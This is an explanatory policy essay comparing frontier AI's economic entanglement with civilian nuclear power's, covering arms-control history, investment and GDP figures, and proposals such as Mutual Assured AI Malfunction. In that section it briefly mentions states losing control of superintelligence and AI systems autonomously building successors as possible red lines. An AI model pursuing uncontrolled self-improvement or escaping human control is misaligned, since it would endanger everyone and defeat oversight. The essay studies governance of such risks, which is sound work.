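# AI's economic role as a barrier to restraint, compared with civilian nuclear power

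## What is the argument, and what must a reader know first?

Since 1945 governments have accepted many limits on nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing them in the atmosphere in 1963 and later capped and cut their arsenals, and nearly every country without such weapons has promised by treaty not to acquire them. Researchers and officials now ask whether states could limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, in a similar way. A common reply is that restraint, a state's acceptance of limits on its own development of a dangerous technology, should be harder for AI for economic reasons. On this argument, states could accept nuclear restraint without much economic loss because civilian nuclear power was a small part of most economies and because a country could generate nuclear electricity without taking the steps that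 yield a bomb. Frontier AI, by contrast, attracts private investment worth several percent of US output and has no such dangerous step that a country could leave out.

Different authors supply the two parts of this argument, one about economics and one about whether civil and military uses can be separated. The historian Tooze states the economic part most bluntly in *Against historic normalization*, a newsletter essay of October 2026. He holds that political economy distinguishes the present AI race from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He passes on a remark by a colleague, Esteban Actis, that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Actis had added that halting the AI boom in 2026 would bring down the US economy, which leaves no incentive to brake. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*,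 argue that a sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes made it much easier to stop the spread of weapons, and that AI has no such line. Dasdan (2025) joins the two parts in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper that compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions. In his own classification, which is not a measurement, nuclear technology is separable and AI is inseparable, meaning that the same AI systems have both military and economic value.

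Tooze's comparison has a weakness. The Manhattan Project was a secret weapons programme with no customers or shareholders, so closing it would not have affected the stock market. The proper counterpart to commercial AI is the civilian reactor industry, together with the hopes governments placed in it, and that history is less clear-cut.

The argument also treats an industry's size separately from its separability, meaning whether a country can drop the step a limit forbids and keep the rest of the technology. A limit costs a country whatever part of the technology's value depends on the forbidden step. That cost is low if the step is separable, however large the industry has grown. Otherwise, it rises with economic entanglement, the degree to which a technology's output, investment, share values and users are bound up with the rest of the economy. The cost of a limit at the frontier of AI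 therefore depends heavily on how much of AI's value would survive it, not only on AI's size.

The argument contains three claims, which need separate evidence:

- Limits on frontier AI would cost a country more than limits on nuclear technology did.
- Outsiders would find it harder to pick out a threatening AI project among commercial ones than to pick out a weapons programme among power programmes.
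- A state that tries to hold a rival back by threats could demand less of it, since a government will resist an order to stop work on which much of its economy depends.

### From reactor to bomb, and from chip to product

A reactor makes heat from a controlled chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Uranium-235 sustains this reaction, but it makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and most power reactors need fuel with a few percent. Enrichment plants raise the share, usually with centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. If the operators continue to about 90 percent, they have material for a bomb. Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. It stays in the intensely radioactive used fuel until a chemical plant extracts it, which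 is called reprocessing. States build nuclear weapons from highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, so a country with an ordinary power reactor still needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant to make a bomb. A power programme can manage without reprocessing, but Klyman and Piliero go too far when they write that it has no peaceful purpose, because France reprocesses commercially to make new reactor fuel.

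Frontier AI requires compute, the processing power of specialised chips that companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. In training, those chips run for weeks or months, adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Inference means running that model, as happens each time a chatbot answers a question or an AI agent writes software. Companies build products around inference, and the same model can underlie both an office assistant and a defence ministry's tool for sorting intelligence reports. Many of the chips that train models can also run them. AI resembles the nuclear case mainly in its reliance on scarce physical inputs. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production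 of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The stages after the chip are less similar. Klyman and Piliero observe that a system that helps chemists synthesise new drug compounds could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. No step between chip and product obviously corresponds to the reprocessing plant that a peaceful country can decline to build.

### Giving up the dangerous step, and recognising it

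People often conflate two properties of "dual-use" technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military applications. Separability is whether a country can give up the dangerous step and keep the civilian benefit. Distinguishability is whether an outside observer can tell a military use from a civilian one.

Nuclear power can be separated from weapons, but the purpose of an enrichment plant is hard to verify. A country can buy reactor fuel abroad and generate electricity without enriching uranium itself or reprocessing used fuel. If it does build an enrichment plant and declares that it will make only reactor fuel, satellite photographs can't confirm this, because the halls and centrifuges look much the same whatever the plant is for. Inspectors inside the plant can measure what it produces today, but not whether its owners intend to turn it to higher enrichment later.

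Separability also makes distinguishability matter less. If a country has agreed not to have an enrichment plant, observers don't need to work out what a plant is for, because its existence breaks the agreement. If AI has no equivalent step to forbid, observers would have to judge the purpose of data centres that companies have strong commercial reasons to build.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add integration, meaning how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, and outsiders can observe its infrastructure. AI's civilian and military applications are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. In their view, this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where checking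 compliance would mean prying into military and economic secrets. They think this could change, and propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through watermarks or distinct hardware. If that worked, how easily military AI can be told apart from civilian AI would depend partly on how it is designed.

### A treaty and a threat

States can arrive at restraint by agreement or under pressure, and the debate about AI has a reference point for each.

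The agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check for diversion of nuclear material. In return, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members agree to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The NPT does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, so a member may lawfully own a plant that could produce bomb material if it keeps the plant under safeguards and uses it only for peaceful purposes. Many later disputes grew out of that permission.

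Security is another explanation for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), besides the low economic cost of its limits. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz (2025) summarises in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. If they are right, the low cost may have contributed to restraint without being its main cause.

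The threat is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They are concerned about superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that obtained it alone might dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it might endanger them all, so rivals have reason to stop any state from trying to build it. Under MAIM, they would respond to an aggressive bid for AI dominance with sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and each state would hold back because it expected this response.

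The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. But under MAIM a state threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack, so it must recognise the project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to spare data centres that merely run consumer AI services, so the state must be able to tell these from the projects it threatens. One possible red line, an activity that a state says it will answer with force or another penalty, is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors through fully autonomous research. Critics, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Refining MAIM* and Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that the red lines are unclear and the threats doubtful.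 Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge part of the economic problem in a passage on "irreversible entanglement", where they warn that switching AI off becomes more disruptive as society comes to depend on it.

### Who makes the nuclear comparison, and who rejects it

Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are now everywhere in American policy debate. People use them for opposite purposes. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". By contrast, Horowitz and Kahn report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both held up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which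 was created after the Manhattan Project, as a model for governing AI.

Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison for three reasons. AI has far wider uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has no input that governments can withhold as reliably as plutonium and enriched uranium, because chips are smuggled and better algorithms can partly replace them. And AI's strategic value rises by degrees, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not. Only the point about wide use belongs to the economic argument. The point about inputs concerns keeping a technology from others, and it applies less when a government chooses to limit companies on its own territory. The lack of a threshold matters a lot for deterrence, because a threat must forbid some recognisable act. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, if it arrives, might create such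 a threshold.

Several papers take positions between fully using the nuclear analogy and fully rejecting it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adopts nuclear arms control as its main framework, partly because the stakes are comparable and partly because AI researchers already have intuitions about nuclear deterrence. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, borrows methods from arms control for weighing inspection against secrecy but calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". He points out that some nuclear agreements rested on parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race that might end in a lasting monopoly may lack both. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* identifies the leading role of private companies as one of the main differences between AI and the nuclear case.

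Hatz provides the most systematic review of the scholarship, covering 43 works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or institutions. Some examine the first attempts by scientists and officials to control nuclear technology in the 1940s. Others adapt ideas about deterrence and arms races, as MAIM does. A third group designs international institutions and agreements, often drawing on the IAEA, and a newer group applies the nuclear industry's safety rules and liability law to the domestic regulation of AI companies. Hatz excluded works that discuss the analogy but don't engage closely with a nuclear case or don't make recommendations, so her sample probably leans towards people who find the analogy useful.

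The works she reviewed justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies have transformative potential, dual uses and the capacity for large-scale harm. The differences they list most often are AI's basis in software, its rapid progress, the dominance of private industry, the difficulty of verification and the lack of shared alarm like that after Hiroshima. The list does not include the cost to the wider economy of limiting AI, although the role of private industry is closely related.

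Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts for analysing rivalry between states, makes ambitious proposals thinkable, and provides warnings, such as that a policy which worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI. The economic argument is a warning of this kind. It also shares a weakness that Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the scholars in her review, acknowledge in their own work: there is only one nuclear history to learn from. Nobody can observe what governments would have accepted if as much of the economy had come to depend on reactors as their early promoters hoped.

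## How much did civilian nuclear power weigh in national economies, and how much does frontier AI?

Civilian nuclear power was a small part of the US economy even when utilities were spending most heavily on reactors. Current investment in AI data centres, chips and their power supply is already several times larger as a share of GDP. The gap is narrower if one counts only what the investment adds to US production. In France, nuclear power has mattered far more than its monetary value suggests.

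All the AI figures below overstate how much economic activity a limit on frontier development alone would put at risk. National statistics do not count frontier AI separately, and the data centres that train new models also run older ones and ordinary business software.

### Investment

The US national accounts group reactors with other power plants, so they give only an upper limit for nuclear construction. FRED's *Private fixed investment in structures* (2026), a series in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts private investment in all electric-power structures at $17.1 billion in 1982, the highest annual figure of the 1970s and 1980s. That was 0.5 percent of that year's GDP of about $3.34 trillion, down from a little under 0.6 percent in 1977.

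That series leaves out publicly owned utilities and some machinery. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report on nuclear power by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, uses a wider measure: utilities' financing of new plant of every kind. This rose from about $10 billion in 1970 to over $28 billion in 1982. Both sums were between 0.8 and 0.9 percent of that year's GDP, so inflation and growth explain most of the increase. Assuming half the 1982 money went into reactors, nuclear construction took about 0.4 percent of GDP.

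France built faster relative to its size. Its national audit office later estimated that its 58 reactors cost roughly €96 billion to build, in 2010 prices. Spread over the two decades in which France built most of them, that is also about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, though the share was higher in the busiest years around 1980.

For AI, the economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, puts spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about 2.5 percent of US GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). Because American companies already bought plenty of computers before the boom, he also measures spending above the 2015–2022 trend. That had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026 and was heading for 1.6 percent by the end of the year. The research group Epoch AI makes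 a similar correction, but counts only above-trend spending on computers and all spending on data-centre construction.

The larger AI figure is about three times the ceiling for nuclear construction, and the smaller is one and a half times that ceiling. The ceiling also includes every coal plant that American utilities were building, so the real ratios must be higher. The claim that AI investment is larger than nuclear investment was at its peak therefore holds on either measure.

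### Why estimates of AI's share of growth disagree

Estimates of how much AI adds to American economic growth vary widely, mostly because of imports. Commentators often describe AI as the economy's main support, and Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, a note from the investment firm, attributes about 1.3 percentage points of growth over three quarters to AI investment, out of roughly 2 percent in total. Other analysts using similar data find that AI adds almost nothing.

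Statisticians calculate GDP by adding consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, and subtracting imports. Suppose an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan. Investment and imports both rise by $100 million, so GDP doesn't change, because nobody in the United States made the servers. If the company also pays an American builder $30 million for the building that houses them, GDP rises by $30 million. An analyst who looks only at investment will report a contribution of $130 million.

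Apollo adds up categories of investment, led by software and computers, and describes no deduction for imports. The economist Menzie Chinn deducts them in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser. He finds that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software roughly equalled imports of computers, their accessories and semiconductors, so their net contribution to growth was close to zero. He acknowledges that his method does not separate out the construction of data centres and power stations, where most of the domestic work lies. His co-blogger James Hamilton had drawn a milder conclusion from the first official estimate, writing in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment was making a big contribution but that imports left a "more modest" net one.

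The third quarter was also unusual. Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent. Analysts at the firm Эйлер, quoted in Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), estimated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth. They linked the surge in imports partly to a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products due in December, which gave buyers a reason to import early. The accounts subtract imports only to cancel equipment already counted as investment, so the estimate doesn't mean that buying foreign chips reduced American production.

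Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how large the economy would have been without the boom, which neither Apollo's method nor Chinn's can do. He assumes that 75 percent of the extra equipment and construction came from abroad, including about 90 percent of the computers, 80 percent of the communications equipment and 10 percent of the building work. The model also allows for the Federal Reserve raising interest rates in response to the extra demand, which discourages house-building and other investment. On these assumptions, the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6 percent including the spending that came from higher share prices.

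Furman calls this one model and not the definitive truth, and he leaves out any productivity gain from using AI. Still, private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, which is some sign of the displacement the model predicts.

After subtracting imports, the AI buildout is so far roughly similar in size to the reactor programme as a share of US GDP. Americans spend 1.3 percent of GDP on the buildout above trend, but about 1 percentage point of that goes to foreign suppliers, leaving 0.3 points at home. The 0.4 percent of GDP estimated above for nuclear construction was mostly domestic production, because American firms designed and largely built the country's reactors. This weakens the claim that stopping the AI buildout would bring down the US economy through lost construction and equipment orders,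 though a halt could also do damage through the stock market.

GDP can also understate AI's economic role. In *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, an article in the IMF's magazine, Estevão (2026) argues that official data overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they record huge capital outlays, but understate its wider effect. Companies often book the cost of training a model or refining its data as a running expense, so it isn't counted as investment, and official data are slow to register productivity gains at the firms that use the model. If he is right, AI's weight in the economy will look smallest while businesses are only starting to rely on it.

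### The value of what each technology produces

For nuclear power, a rough value of output is the electricity generated multiplied by its wholesale price. Visualizing Energy's *Watch the history of nuclear power in the U.S* gives US output as 775 terawatt-hours, about 18 percent of the electricity from the country's utility-scale plants. A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours. Taking $50 per megawatt-hour as a typical recent price, and the GDP of about $33.6 trillion that Furman's figures imply:

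775 million MWh × $50 = $38.8 billion

$38.8 billion ÷ $33.6 trillion = 0.12 percent of GDP

The result doesn't depend much on the price. At $140, close to what American customers pay on average including grid costs, it is still only about 0.3 percent.

France is the strongest counterexample to the idea that nuclear power is economically modest. Its reactors generate about 360 terawatt-hours in a normal recent year, roughly two-thirds of the country's electricity, in an economy of about €3 trillion. At €60 per megawatt-hour:

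360 million MWh × €60 = €21.6 billion

€21.6 billion ÷ €3 trillion = 0.7 percent of GDP

That share is about six times the American one, and at €100 it would be 1.2 percent. Even in the country that went furthest with nuclear power, the reactors' direct output is worth about 1 percent of the economy.

A matching number for AI is harder to find. Adding up company revenues counts some money twice, because an AI developer's payments for computing are also a cloud company's revenue. Revenue also includes sales to foreign customers and leaves out the value of free services. Developers' sales still give a sense of scale. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took in roughly $13 billion in 2025, about a third of the wholesale value of US nuclear electricity. The industry's sales have grown very fast since, so AI has probably overtaken nuclear power on this measure. But investment in AI has far exceeded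 the output meant to justify it, whereas the value of nuclear power today comes from plants that utilities paid for decades ago.

### Share values and debt

AI differs most clearly from nuclear power in the stock market. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their value more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half. These figures imply that the seven made up around 14 percent of the market then and make up about a quarter now. Only part of that value rests on AI, since such companies also sell advertising, software and cloud storage, and a much smaller part rests on frontier models.

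Nuclear power had no separate stock-market value during its years of expansion, because investors could hardly buy it on its own. American reactors belonged to regulated utilities that also owned coal plants and power lines, and the main manufacturers, General Electric and Westinghouse, sold everything from turbines to household appliances. In France, the state fully owned Électricité de France, the utility that built the reactors, so the programme had no share price.

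American utility investors suffered when the reactor boom ended. The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter, *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, records that the share of utilities with one of the top two bond ratings fell from almost 80 percent at the start of the 1970s to less than a quarter by the early 1980s. In 1981 utility shares sold on average for 70 percent of the book value of the companies' assets. Utilities cancelled over 100 reactors between 1972 and 1983, mainly because electricity demand grew less than half as fast as they had planned for and construction costs rose sharply. Sunk costs at the sites where they had spent at least $50 million each totaled almost $10 billion in 1982 dollars, or about 0.3 percent of one year's GDP.

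These were heavy losses for particular companies and regions. *Financial Condition of the U.S. Electric Utility Industry* (Congressional Budget Office, 1986) calculated that letting the most distressed utilities recover all their building costs at once would raise electricity prices in their areas by 15 to 70 percent in the first year. Even a bankruptcy, it concluded, would be unlikely to interrupt supply. The United States gave up a large part of its planned nuclear industry for commercial reasons without a national slump. But this is weak evidence about AI, because the cancellations were spread over a decade and involved far less wealth.

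Debt also ties the AI buildout to the wider economy. Between 2020 and 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle more than quadrupled their combined annual capital spending, from roughly $97 billion to over $400 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, expects in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that this spending will pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. The companies are therefore turning to leases, joint ventures and private lenders. In an October interview with Brookings, Van Nieuwerburgh gave a preliminary estimate that such structures have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt, roughly half of it held by banks (Chinese transcript in 许, *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*). A government that stopped the buildout would have to consider those lenders as well as the technology companies'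 shareholders.

### Who depends on each technology

A product's monetary value understates how much an economy depends on it when the product is hard to replace. A nuclear plant's electricity is identical to a coal plant's, so other plants can replace it if they have spare capacity. In the early 1980s, US generating capacity exceeded peak demand by about a third, so American customers could have lost reactors and hardly noticed.

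France had no comparable reserve. In 2022 corrosion checks and repairs closed many of its reactors at once, and the country became a net importer of electricity for the first time in more than forty years. The nuclear sector's share of GDP, less than 1 percent in a normal year, understated its importance, because nearly every household and factory needed the electricity it supplied and nobody could replace that supply quickly.

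AI is very widely used, but fewer of its users depend on it to that degree. Estevão observed in March 2026 that many firms were experimenting with AI but fewer were using it at scale. A company that tries out an AI assistant can go back to its earlier methods with some loss of speed. A company that has rebuilt its software or customer service around AI can't easily go back, and there will likely be more such companies.

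Countries that make AI equipment are currently more exposed than most of those that use it. The imported part of the American buildout comes to about $340 billion a year, or about 1 percent of US GDP. Several countries share those sales, but they are large relative to an economy like Taiwan's, which produces roughly $1 trillion a year. The chipmaker TSMC made up about two-fifths of the value of Taiwan's stock market in 2025. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and semiconductors of all kinds brought in about a quarter of the country's export earnings that year. Spending on imported equipment doesn't count towards American GDP, which makes AI's contribution there look small, but it adds to GDP in Taiwan and South Korea as exports. A limit agreed between Washington and Beijing would impose large losses on Taiwan and South Korea, which might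 have had no part in the decision.

China's exposure is harder to measure, and its government's targets show its intentions better than its present dependence. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal for 2030 of more than 1 trillion yuan a year from the core AI industry and more than 10 trillion from related industries. Those sums equal 0.7 and 7 percent of China's 2025 GDP of about 140 trillion yuan, but the true shares would be lower because the targets measure gross sales and GDP measures value added. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for use instead of sales, calling for the adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. If China comes close to those levels, a limit on AI would affect most of its economy and not only its technology companies.

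### Present weight and expected weight

Much of the case that AI is too big to restrain rests on forecasts. The most prominent is Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the US buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. He starts from the cost of a campus that draws one gigawatt, about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. He then estimates how many gigawatts developers will complete by 2032, which is 183 in his central case. The $10.3 trillion also includes money spent by then on projects that will open later.

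Van Nieuwerburgh compares this with earlier American investment booms, and the comparison has changed considerably between versions of the paper. In a March 2026 draft, he multiplied a round 200 gigawatts by the cost per site to get 2.8 percent of GDP. Six months later the projection was almost a third higher, and he had also revised the historical figures.

| Average yearly investment, percent of US GDP | March 2026 | September–October 2026 |
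|---|---|---|
| AI buildout, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8 | 3.63 |
| Railroads, late 19th century | 2.4 | 2.24 |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8 | 1.10 |
| Interstate highways | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Electrification | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Van Nieuwerburgh warned in the Brookings interview that the historical figures were calculated in different ways, as EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reported. The railroad estimate leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, while the AI estimate includes chips, their nearest equivalent. In the transcript that 许 published, Van Nieuwerburgh adds that railroad investment passed 4 percent of GDP in some years, and that his own projection for AI would fall to about 3 percent if AI made the economy grow much faster. The planned buildout would therefore be among the largest in American history, though it is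 less certain whether it would exceed the railroads.

The projection also depends on how much of the announced capacity developers complete. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that they will never finish 227 of the roughly 527 gigawatts in the pipeline, or 43 percent. American utilities cancelled a similar share of their reactor capacity, about 110 of the 246 gigawatts they ever ordered. The utilities did not expect those cancellations, but the projected average of 3.63 percent already allows for the unfinished projects. The average would be lower if developers completed less than he assumes.

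*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* estimates AI's future share of the economy from companies' current spending, assuming that firms invest only as much as they expect to earn back. It puts that share at 8 to 39 percent in 2030, depending on whether further jumps in investment follow. Even 8 percent is more than ten times the share of French GDP that reactors produce today. But the estimate is only reliable if the companies' expectations are, and heavy investors have misjudged demand before. In 1972 American utilities overestimated the generating capacity they would build in the early 1980s by 60 percent. Applying the same method to their construction plans would have predicted a far larger nuclear industry than the one that exists.

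Expectations can influence policy even if they turn out to be wrong, because a government deciding whether to accept a limit weighs the growth it believes it would give up. For that decision, the fair comparison with AI's projected trillions is the economic gains from atomic energy that officials were forecasting when they negotiated the first nuclear limits, rather than the 0.12 percent of GDP that American reactors produce today.

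## Did hopes of a nuclear-powered economy make limits harder to accept after 1945?

No reactor had generated useful electricity when governments first negotiated over atomic energy in 1946, so its economic value was entirely a forecast. Despite high hopes for nuclear power, the United States proposed stricter international control than governments have ever accepted. But those hopes made a ban on the whole technology unattractive, so the negotiators had to argue over who would own and run the future industry. The Soviet Union gave this question of ownership and operation as one of its reasons for refusing the American plan, though the US monopoly of the bomb probably mattered more. From 1953, the same hopes encouraged governments to spread reactors around the world.

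### A plan to take the dangerous steps out of national hands

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for talks at the United Nations. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power producer. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from General Electric, the chemical firm Monsanto and a telephone company.

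Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, that inspection alone could not prevent an arms race, because inspectors would have to establish what each country meant to do with its plants. They cited an estimate that one large enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments.

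They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations instead. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, a metal from which reactors can also make fuel. It would run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, such as using radioactive materials in medicine, building small research reactors, and generating electricity with fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

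The plan would have taken a large part of the future industry away from national control. The licensed power stations would need fuel from the Authority's own reactors, which would also produce usable energy. Barnard and colleagues estimated that each kilowatt from a licensed reactor would require about one kilowatt from the Authority's dangerous reactors, so about half of all atomic power would be an international monopoly. The Authority would also have to spread its plants among countries, so that no country could gain a decisive military advantage by seizing the plants on its territory. The consultants left for later negotiation how the Authority would reconcile this distribution with the demand for electricity, and how it would sell power inside national economies.

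They had fairly modest expectations for atomic power. They relied on a scientific panel that included Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor. The panel thought large power stations were feasible in the near future, but saw them mainly as a supplement to coal and oil. It expected atomic energy to be worth more as a research tool than as a source of power. Few businesses stood to lose from limits, since uranium and thorium still had limited commercial uses. In August 1946 Congress made the production and ownership of fissile material a government monopoly, so no American company had a reactor business to defend.

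These hopes also helped make the case for the plan. Barnard and colleagues wrote that if atomic energy could only destroy, the incentive to suppress it entirely might be very great, and noted that some people had suggested doing so. They thought its benefits would help the Authority recruit able scientists, who would have little interest in joining a police force. In *Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning* (1957), the economist Tybout called these commercial hopes the "cornerstone" of the American proposals. A share in the benefits was part of what the United States was offering other countries in return for giving up national control.

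Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, changed some of its terms. The consultants had insisted on international operation of the dangerous activities, but in *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, he asked for the looser "managerial control or ownership". He was stricter about enforcement. Countries that broke the rules would face certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The consultants had not proposed removing the veto. Like the consultants, Baruch allowed the United States to keep making bombs during a transition, but it would stop and dispose of its stock once the control system was working.

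### How much did the Soviet economic objection matter?

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered five days later by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons, which only the United States had, and require their destruction within three months. The Commission approved the American plan on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, the Soviet Union would not give up its veto and justified abstaining by saying that the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

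Gromyko made the economic objection prominently in a speech to the Security Council on 5 March 1947. According to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a newspaper report of the speech, he argued that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs. He said international management would end with countries dividing the profits according to their shareholdings. The Soviet government expected a hostile majority on the controlling body and refused to let that majority interfere in its economic life. Gromyko also accused the United States of seeking a monopoly of atomic energy and insisted that only the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, should punish violations.

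His economic complaint was more about who would make the decisions than about losing cheap electricity. The Soviet state planned its economy centrally, so an outside body that chose where to put reactors and how much fuel they received would have taken over part of that planning. The United States and its allies could have outvoted the Soviet Union on that body.

When Gromyko returned to the subject in June 1948, he first argued that international control made no sense until governments had prohibited atomic weapons, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He attacked the Baruch Plan only afterwards, calling it "a sort of international trust" run by American financial and industrial monopolies. He also complained that the plan described the inspection of raw materials in detail but gave no date for inspecting the plants that made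 nuclear fuel. The Soviet Union might therefore have had to open its mines while the United States kept its plants and its bombs.

Public speeches are poor evidence of which Soviet objection mattered most, but Soviet actions suggest it was the one about the bomb. In August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build one, and the country's first reactor, an experimental step towards making plutonium, started up six days before the vote on the American plan. The first Soviet atomic power station did not open until 1954, and it supplied only five megawatts. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

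Still, the economic objection was not just a pretext. Gromyko told the Council that the Soviet Union accepted inspection and had agreed to start inspecting mines and plants at the same time. It made no similar concession on international ownership. Later in 1948, another Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, told the General Assembly that the ownership proposal was designed to deny the sovereignty of states.

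Economic hopes made agreement harder but were not the main obstacle. If atomic energy had had no civilian use, the negotiators could have closed the plants altogether and avoided the dispute over who should own them. But the talks would probably still have failed, because the United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The two countries also disagreed about the veto.

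Both governments put weapons ahead of electricity. Tybout writes that the United States postponed its commercial hopes because it needed atomic fuel for bombs, and that the prospect of early civilian use faded along with the prospect of agreement. Governments willing to delay the civilian benefits for an arms race could presumably have delayed them for an effective agreement too, if they had trusted one.

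### What was atomic power expected to be worth?

The most famous forecast came well after the Baruch Plan had failed. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that ran the weapons programme and promoted reactors, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the same passage he looked forward to an end to famine and to much longer lives. People still dispute whether he meant ordinary reactors or fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms. Either way, it was a hope for the next generation rather than an engineering estimate.

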